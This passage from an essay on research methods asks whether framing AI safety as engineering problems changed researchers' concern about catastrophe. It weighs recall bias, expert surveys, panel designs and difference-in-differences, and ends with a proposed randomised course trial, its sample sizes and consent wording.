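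Michael Conway and Ross tested this in 1984 with a study skills course. All participants rated their own skills. Some then took the course while the others stayed on a waiting list, and three weeks later both groups tried to recall their first ratings. Those who had taken the course recalled lower ratings than they had given, while the waiting group showed no consistent error. The course takers did no better in the exam, but six months later, according to PsyBlog, they remembered having done better than they had.

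Evaluations of AI safety courses and fellowships may overcount converts if they rely on graduates' memories. A person who has given up a summer to study AI risk has a reason to remember knowing and caring less beforehand than they did. If asked on the last day, "How concerned were you before the programme?", someone who was already concerned could therefore look like a convert. Asking about their concern on the first day would reduce this risk and take almost no effort.

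Conversion also makes a better story. A scientist who says "I used to think this was nonsense" is more persuasive, and more interesting to a journalist, than one who has been worried since 19. Organisations that recruit people like such stories too, because they show that recruitment works. A researcher who was mildly uneasy in 2014 and very uneasy in 2023 can truthfully emphasise either the early unease or the change.

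Since the release of ChatGPT, researchers have also had a ready-made account of how their views changed, in which everyone became worried about AI in 2023. If Ross is right, a researcher who now tries to remember 2019 may start from their present worry, subtract the change everyone is supposed to have gone through, and so report a conversion that never happened. Another, who thinks of themselves as having always been careful about technology, may subtract nothing and so overlook a real conversion. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out across a sample.

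### Knowing what did the persuading

A person who correctly remembers changing their mind may still be wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

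Maier then asked the subjects how they had thought of the solution. Most said it had just come to them. One subject, a psychology professor, described a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own judgements are usually picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. These explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. ChatGPT was both, so Bengio's account may well be correct. But he would probably have given the same account if a conversation with a student had influenced him more, and outsiders would have found it just as convincing.

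Interviews are likely to understate any influence the engineering framing had, because that influence would mostly have been gradual. It might have come through many small surprises about what a reward function leaves out, or through two years of lunches with people who took extinction seriously. An interviewee is more likely to name a book, a chatbot or a particular evening. Interviewers should therefore ask about things that other evidence can confirm, rather than "What changed your mind?" They could ask which papers the person read in their first year, whom they worked with, and whether they ever argued about superintelligence by email. Any such emails would be better evidence than the person's memory.

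## Repeated surveys and the order of events

People can report their current views more accurately than the views they held nine years ago. If someone had asked the same researchers the same questions every year from 2014, and recorded when each first encountered the engineering framing, we could avoid most of the problems of relying on memory. Nobody did exactly this, though several surveys did part of it.

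### Why one survey can't show direction

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though the results table gives 77%.

Agreeing with the first statement is weak evidence of serious worry. While 77% agreed with it, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, because a person can want colleagues to attend to a danger and still think that others exaggerate it.

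Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew less about it were more inclined to think the risks overstated, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

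Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, that is encouraging for the engineering framing, because teaching people about scalable oversight would tend to worry them. But the same figures would appear if people had worried first and then read about the subject. Someone frightened by *Superintelligence* in 2014 would very likely know what scalable oversight is ten years later.

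A third possibility is that working in safety explains both the concern and the familiarity with safety terms. Safety researchers, who learn this vocabulary at work, made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Only about 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so a few safety researchers could account for much of the gap. Field also warns that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and only about one in ten of those he emailed did.

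Surveying the same 111 people again a few years later would help. If, among those who were unworried the first time, the ones who knew about scalable oversight became worried more often, that would suggest that learning leads to concern. If, among those who had never heard of it, the worried ones learned about it more often, that would suggest that concern leads to learning. Both could be true. A taste for long arguments about the future might still explain either pattern.

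### What machine learning researchers said from 2016 to 2023

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues was the first in a series from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results for 2022 and 2023. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put one of the same questions to a similar group, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Respondents estimated how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if machines could one day do people's work better than people.

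| When | Authors invited | Replies | Median answer | Events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Two leading conferences | 352 | 5% | |
| September 2019–March 2020 | The same two conferences, plus the 2016 respondents | 524, plus 84 from 2016 | 2% | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| June–August 2022 | The same two conferences | 738 | 5% | GPT-3 |
| October 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 5% | ChatGPT; the extinction statement |

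The median answer hardly moved in seven years. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question about the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer to that question was 5% in both years, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, though only 149 people answered it in 2022.

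Researchers did notice what was happening, and these surveys can evidently detect a large change of view. In the journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines beating people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. It then moved to 2047 in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT.

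Attitudes to safety research changed at a different time. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Grace and colleagues found only a slight rise between 2022 and 2023, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. The share who thought Stuart Russell's argument pointed to an important problem, or one of the most important in the field, rose from 39% to 54% between 2016 and 2023.

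This is roughly what would happen if the engineering framing had made safety respectable without frightening many people. It would also happen if researchers had simply seen more systems misbehave, because the survey's examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and more robust. A researcher could want more of that work after repeated problems with an image classifier.

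*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives some idea of opinion before the framing existed. It reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the 100 most cited authors in AI, 29 replied, and on average they gave an 8% chance of an extremely bad outcome, defined as an existential catastrophe. That is very close to the 2023 average of 9%, although the earlier group was small and senior and was given a less demanding definition of advanced AI. People who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence, surveyed only a few months before the top authors, gave 24% on average, so the choice of respondents can matter much more than the date of the survey.

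Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the computer scientist Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American colleagues. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half thought it negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial. Some computer scientists were therefore concerned about this risk long before anyone tried to recruit people in their field to AI safety.

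### Changes in wording and in who replied

AI Impacts kept almost all of its survey questions identical from year to year, according to its *FAQ*, so their wording is less of a problem for comparisons over time. But Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. It is therefore risky to compare answers about an "extremely bad" outcome in one survey with answers about "extinction" in another, even when both medians are 5%.

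The sample changed more. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the recent authors at the two conferences, and in 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach from six venues. In 2023, authors from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample, so the broader sample probably made little difference.

The people who publish at a conference change over time. Half of the 2023 respondents had spent five years or less in the area of AI where they had worked longest, and many of them were probably still students in 2016. The surveys compare people who published in one year with people who published in another, so they can't show whether someone who was sceptical in 2016 was still sceptical in 2023.

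AI Impacts tried to reduce self-selection among its survey respondents. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and it paid respondents $50. Those who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median probability of human extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, so the figure doesn't come from a worried minority eager to take part.

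Those who had thought a lot gave 9%. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because they are concerned, which is the same difficulty as in Field's survey. (Another of their tables shows 71% of these more thoughtful respondents giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That can't be right if, as they report elsewhere, the group's median answer to the same question was 5%.)

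The main limitation for the engineering framing is that these surveys cover the whole profession. Only 10.3% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and AI Impacts treats that as a rough upper limit on the share who work on existential safety. Even if reward hacking had converted all of them, the profession's median answer might not have moved. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ in October 2025.

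### Separating changed minds from recruitment

Even in a survey confined to AI safety, a rise in concern would not by itself show that anyone had changed their mind. Suppose the field has 100 people, 20 of them seriously worried about catastrophe, and some years later has 200 people, 100 of them worried. Concern has risen from 20% to 50%, but this could happen without any conversions if the original 100 people stayed and 80 of the 100 newcomers were already worried when they joined.

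Suppose that all the original members stayed and that 30 of them are now worried, up from 20. Of the 100 newcomers, 70 were worried when they arrived, and none has changed since. The rise then divides like this:

total rise = rise among original members + newcomers' share of the field × (worry among newcomers − worry among original members now)

30 = 10 + 0.5 × (70 − 30)

Of the 30-point rise, 10 points came from changed minds and 20 from recruitment. Two surveys that each took a fresh sample would show only that the worried share rose from 20% to 50%. That rise fits equally well with no changed minds, if 80 of the newcomers arrived worried, or with many, if 70 of the original members but only 30 of the newcomers were worried by the end.

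The split also depends a little on which change is counted first. If the newcomers had joined and nobody had changed their mind, 90 of the 200 would be worried, or 45%. Recruitment would then account for 25 of the 30 points and changed minds for the other 5, because the original members are only half of the enlarged field. Both splits are correct. Counting changed minds first measures the change among the original members, which is closer to the question about conversion, while counting recruitment first measures how much that change affected the field as it is now.

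The 10-point rise is also a net figure. Perhaps 10 people became worried and nobody stopped, or perhaps 18 became worried and 8 stopped. Departures can also make it look as if people became worried. If 30 unworried people had left the original 100 and nobody had changed their mind, 20 of the remaining 70 would be worried. That is 29%, almost the same rise as in the example.

A large recruitment effect is quite plausible, because discussions of AI risk attract people who are already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% on average. AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a mean of 16.2% on a very similar question. Part of the gap may come from the wording and from two years of progress, but a field that recruited from such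 audiences would become more worried even if nobody changed their mind.

Neither part of the sum measures the framing effect. The original members who changed their minds may have done so because of ChatGPT. A newcomer who "arrived worried" may have read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an undergraduate and become worried through working on its problems before entering the field. That person would be counted under recruitment, even though the framing persuaded them.

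### Surveys that return to the same people

A panel survey measures changed minds directly by questioning the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, heard from 84, and could match the forecasts of 49 of them across the two surveys. As far as they knew, nobody had asked the same group to forecast AI progress a second time before.

The comparison shows why it is useful to survey the same people again. Among everyone who replied each year, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines matching or beating people at nearly everything moved from 2058 to 2060, so opinion looked stable. Among the 49 people in the panel, it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that shift could easily be due to chance, as the authors acknowledge.

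The team did not report the same comparison for catastrophe. They pooled the panel's answers about an extremely bad outcome with those of the new respondents, so the median of 2% describes all 373 people who answered. If the team still has matched answers to that question from both years, those answers would be very useful, because the first set dates from just before the engineering framing appeared in its purest form and the second from about three years after. With about 49 people, though, only a large shift would be detectable.

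In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a more ambitious project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) in regular waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. In the ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about major harms caused by AI (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). If it repeats those questions, it will be able to see which individuals become more worried and when.

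*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests asking the same experts repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Noise is a serious problem with only two rounds. Suppose 100 people never change their minds, but each has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box in each round. About five will seem to have become worried, and about five to have stopped worrying. In a third round, most people who had ticked the wrong box would tick the right one, whereas a real convert would still say they were worried.

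The panel also shows how easily readers can misunderstand a carefully worded question. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected. A historian who compared that 23% with an ordinary probability from another survey could wrongly conclude that opinion had changed.

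The panel began about ten years too late to record what its members thought before they encountered the engineering framing. By the first survey, they had already lived through ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The panel could still provide a good deal of information about anyone who enters the field from now on.

None of these projects set out to study how people enter AI safety. Field asked for people's current job and their years of experience in machine learning. Zhang and colleagues asked how familiar they were with AI safety, and AI Impacts asked how much they had thought about very capable machines. None of the three reports when respondents began safety work or what drew them to it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's reports on its panel are about forecasts. Any of these surveys would be much more useful if it also asked what year people first worked on something they would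 call AI safety and what they worked on before. People can usually answer both questions correctly, and an investigator can check the answers against their publications. Asking what drew them to safety work is also worthwhile, but the answers would have the same weaknesses as other recollections.

### Using the timing of a change

If the engineering framing changed people's minds, their concern should have grown after they encountered it, and some of that growth should have come before the events that raised concern more widely. The main ones were the 2020 release of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject; the release of ChatGPT in November 2022; and the May 2023 statement in which many well-known researchers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

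That leaves a window of about four years, from June 2016 to the middle of 2020. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in that window, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was lower than in 2016. This is evidence against the idea that the framing had alarmed the profession as a whole. It is weak evidence about entrants, who were a small part of the profession and whose estimates might have risen.

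A better test would compare entrants with similar researchers who never took up safety problems. Suppose that somebody had surveyed two groups of reinforcement learning researchers early in 2016 and again late in 2019. One group took up safe exploration in between, and the other carried on with robot control. (The numbers are invented.)

| Group | Worried, early 2016 | Worried, late 2019 | Change |
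|---|---|---|---|
| Took up safe exploration | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Carried on with robot control | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

Economists call the comparison difference in differences:

estimated effect = (change among the exposed) − (change among the unexposed) = 15 − 5 = 10 points

Subtracting one group's change in worry from the other's removes two sources of bias. The safety group's higher initial worry, a sign of selection, drops out because the calculation uses only how far each group moved. Anything that worried both groups equally, such as general progress in AI, also cancels out.

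The difference between the two groups' changes equals the framing effect only if both groups would have changed by the same number of points without the framing. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and it is doubtful here. People who choose safe exploration may have been slowly becoming more worried anyway. If they would have gained 12 points without the framing, its true effect is 3 points.

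The estimated effect also depends on the choice of scale. In the example, worry among the robot researchers grew by half, from 10% to 15%. If worry in the safety group would also have grown by half without the framing, it would have reached 30%, and the effect is 5 points instead of 10. The data don't show whether to expect equal growth in points or in proportion.

The usual check is whether the groups were already diverging over several years before the exposure. This would require at least two surveys of the same people from before mid-2016. Müller and Bostrom's survey and the first AI Impacts survey are both early enough, but they covered different groups and used different definitions.

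Researchers encountered the safety framing at different times, which helps separate its effect from that of progress in AI. Some took up safety problems in 2017 and others in 2021, while ChatGPT reached everyone in the same week. If worry tended to rise about a year after each person started, whichever year that was, progress in AI would be a poor explanation. If it tended to rise in the year before they started, concern probably drew them to the work.

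Contact between the groups would make the estimate too low. A robotics researcher who shares an office with someone working on reward hacking has also met the framing, at least in conversation, and may become more worried because of it. A cut-off in 2020 would also miss anyone who found ChatGPT more alarming in 2022 because of their earlier work on reward hacking. A later cut-off would include them, but by then the two groups would also differ in other ways, such as whom they had worked with and what they had seen inside their companies.

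The groups would have to be fairly large. With 50 people in each, and assuming nobody stopped worrying, chance could shift the 10-point estimate by about 12 points in either direction. With 200 in each, the margin would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people in total, and probably very few of them had gone into safety.

### Public statements after concern became common

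In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Similar statements from machine learning researchers were so rare in 2014 that a single one would have been news.

A dated statement can show only that a person's concern began before that date. A warning published in 2013 is therefore very informative, since a paper from 2016 can't have caused it. A signature from July 2026 could have resulted from any proposed cause of concern, including Bostrom's book, a year of work on side effects, persuasive colleagues and the latest model.

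A researcher who voiced worry when few colleagues did probably felt strongly about it, on Kuran's account of when people speak up. Once over a thousand people in the same industry have signed, a mildly uneasy employee can join them at little risk, and might feel awkward about refusing. Some may have signed for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as fear of cyber-attacks or of losing their own jobs to automated research. Some very worried people may not have signed because they distrust the government or didn't want to annoy their employer.

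The 2023 statement was already less informative than the early warnings for the same reasons, although it did mention extinction. It also influenced what came later. A researcher who became worried because Hinton and Bengio had signed it is a real convert, but was converted by an explicit warning about catastrophe, which the engineering framing had left out.

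## Experiments on changing researchers' minds

All the comparisons described so far must account for prior concern, because researchers choose whether to work on safety. An experimenter could remove this self-selection by choosing at random who encounters the engineering framing.

Suppose 2,000 students volunteer for a study, and 200 of them already worry about catastrophe, including 70 who have never told anyone. If a computer splits the volunteers at random into two equal groups, each will have about 100 worried students, about 35 of them silent. Nobody has to find out who they are. The split also roughly balances everything else that might matter, such as a taste for long speculative arguments. One group then takes a course on the engineering problems, and the experimenter later asks everyone for their current views:

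effect of the course = share worried in the group offered it − share worried in the other group

Progress in AI affects the group that takes the course and the group that doesn't equally, so it doesn't explain a difference between them, and the comparison doesn't rely on people remembering what they used to think. But it measures only the average effect, so it can't identify individual converts, and people the course made less concerned offset those it made more concerned.

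No published experiment seems to have done this with machine learning researchers or students. Several studies come close, but nearly all test explicit arguments about catastrophe.

### A five-minute reading

Field included a small randomised experiment in his survey of AI experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. A computer assigned each person one of four passages. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from an essay by the technologist Bill Joy that is mostly about the dangers of other technologies, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

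Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews, but the experiment was too small to support that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, two groups' final answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated could differ by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale by chance alone.

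Of the texts in the experiment, the WIRED article comes closest to the engineering framing, though it is about misuse rather than accidents. Someone could cheaply repeat the study with a few pages of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and many more readers. But five minutes of reading is a poor proxy for a year of work on reward hacking, and Field did not question people again later.

### Four months of paid persuasion

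The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants much more time for explicit argument. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. They estimated the chances of various disasters, then worked in teams to revise their estimates and written reasons. The institute gave prizes for good reasons. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so it also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast.

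Hadshar reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon.

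Another possibility is that the participants hardly argued. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted live calls instead of comment threads. According to a third commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

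### Eight weeks between the worried and the sceptical

The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive exchange in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the exchange, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants came through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search for safety researchers and others who knew the subject.

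The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history. For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarise the opponent's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

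| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 up, 4 down |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 6 down, none up |

(One more sceptic's estimate rose, but only because the original figure contained a typing error.)

Even this small convergence probably overstates the arguments' effect. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave this growing attention as their reason. The project had no control group answering the same questions without joining the debate, which would have shown how much opinions were changing anyway.

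In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought the two sides together. That is true, but nobody has tried it. Results are more mixed among scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

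The 0.12% figure also understates the sceptics' concern. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, which excludes a future in which AI took control but left most people alive. When the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median worried participant 40%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Depending on the question, some sceptics were seriously worried before the project began.

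Resistance to an argument also doesn't show that the argument is bad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that language models later reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while experts gave 21.4%. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

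### What these studies imply about the engineering framing

Both of the institute's studies suggest that explicit argument changes informed people's minds very little within a few months, at least once they have taken a position. Neither study tests the engineering framing, because the arguments were about extinction from the start and participants did no practical work on problems such as training a cleaning robot. The institute chose the 22 people in the second study for their opinions, and most of the sceptics were forecasters, not machine learning researchers.

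One finding gives the engineering framing some support. The sceptics usually distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. They gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, they expected their estimate of existential risk to rise from 0.1% to 1%. But they were only predicting how they would react, and although watching a program cheat its reward is also a demonstration, it is far less frightening.

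Each side also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That fits the indirect route, in which the framing brings people into the field and their colleagues then persuade them.

Newcomers may be easier to move than people with settled views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares of MIRI argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, a machine learning student who has never thought about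 catastrophe is probably more like those 15 newcomers than like a superforecaster.

### A trial with three courses

The missing experiment would invite machine learning students at random to one of three courses of equal length, taught equally well and worth the same credit:

- An engineering course on side effects, reward hacking and the other problems of 2016, with practical exercises and no claims about catastrophe.
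- A course that argues openly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and includes the main objections.
- A technical course on something unrelated, such as making neural networks run faster.

Comparing the engineering course with the unrelated one would estimate the framing effect, meaning the conversions that would not have happened otherwise. Comparing the engineering course with the catastrophe course would show whether frankness would have persuaded more students or driven them away, which matters more to someone designing a curriculum.

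Ideally, students would agree to take whichever course they were offered before learning which it was. Otherwise the catastrophe course might attract mainly worried students. An independent team would survey everyone privately before the course, just after it and two years later, and the teachers would never see the answers. In the survey just after the course, some apparent changes of mind would come from students who had merely learned what the teacher wanted to hear. The later survey would show whether any change had lasted. It could also include questions about where people worked and with whom, and the answers would help to separate the direct route from the indirect one.

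The investigators must follow up everyone they invited, including students who never turned up or left after a week. If unworried students got bored and left the engineering course, the worried share of those who finished would rise even if the course changed nobody's mind. Comparing only the students who later went into AI safety would also be a mistake, because the course may affect who does.

A trial started now could not show what effect the framing had in 2016. Today's students have grown up with chatbots, and many will have already heard the extinction argument, so finding little effect might only mean that the framing came too late to matter. A single course might also be too short to show an effect if the real influence comes from years of research.

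### How many students it would take

The number needed depends on how small a change the investigators want to detect. Let p₁ be the share worried after the unrelated course and p₂ the share worried after the engineering course. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number needed in each group is then:

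n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% requires 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 students per group. If 30% of the students don't answer the last survey, the trial has to start with 680 / 0.7, or about 970 per group.

| Share worried | Needed per group | Per group if 30% drop out | Total for three courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 280 | 840 |
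| 10% to 15% | 680 | 970 | 2,900 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 1,960 | 5,900 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 5,500 | 16,400 |

Recruiting extra students can replace those who drop out, but it doesn't correct any bias in who drops out. If 30% of each group dropped out, and the missing students were all worried in one group and all unworried in the other, the estimate could be wrong by 30 points. Money would probably be better spent on paying students well to answer the final survey than on recruiting more of them.

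Students who take a course together also influence one another, so 20 classmates provide less information than 20 strangers. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the class size and r measures how alike classmates' answers are. With classes of 20 and an r of just 0.02, the required sample rises from 680 to about 940. The first survey reduces the number needed, because the investigators can adjust for each student's initial answers. If early and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls by roughly half.

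Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, with another 500 on non-technical work. One group of the trial would outnumber the whole technical field, and three groups, with allowance for dropouts, would be nearly five times its size. The trial therefore can't be run on existing safety researchers, who have already seen the framing anyway. There are far more students, but several universities would have to take part.

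### What to tell the students

Telling students the experiment's full purpose would spoil it. If they knew the investigators were testing whether the engineering course made people fear extinction, they would all start the course thinking about extinction, and the engineering group would no longer have the engineering framing. Some would also give the answer they thought the investigators wanted. Field told participants in the consent form that they would read an excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material", which was honest but gave even the WIRED readers a hint.

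Hiding the purpose altogether would be worse. The courses might change students' fears and career choices, and they have a right to know that before they agree to take part. Secretly testing whether an innocuous course spreads alarm would also strengthen critics' suspicion that the field conceals its motives.

A reasonable compromise is to tell students that the study examines how technical courses affect their views about AI and their career plans, that it assigns courses at random, and that the investigators will explain some details only at the end. All of that is true, and students who dislike the arrangement can refuse. After the final survey, the investigators would explain everything and let anyone withdraw their answers. An ethics committee might consider two years too long to withhold an explanation and insist on telling students sooner, which would make their later answers harder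 to interpret.

The first survey could also reveal the study's purpose, since it has to ask about catastrophe. The investigators could mix that question with others about jobs, privacy and medicine, and ask it of only a random half of the students in each group. If the two halves gave similar answers after the course, the early question probably had little effect on them.
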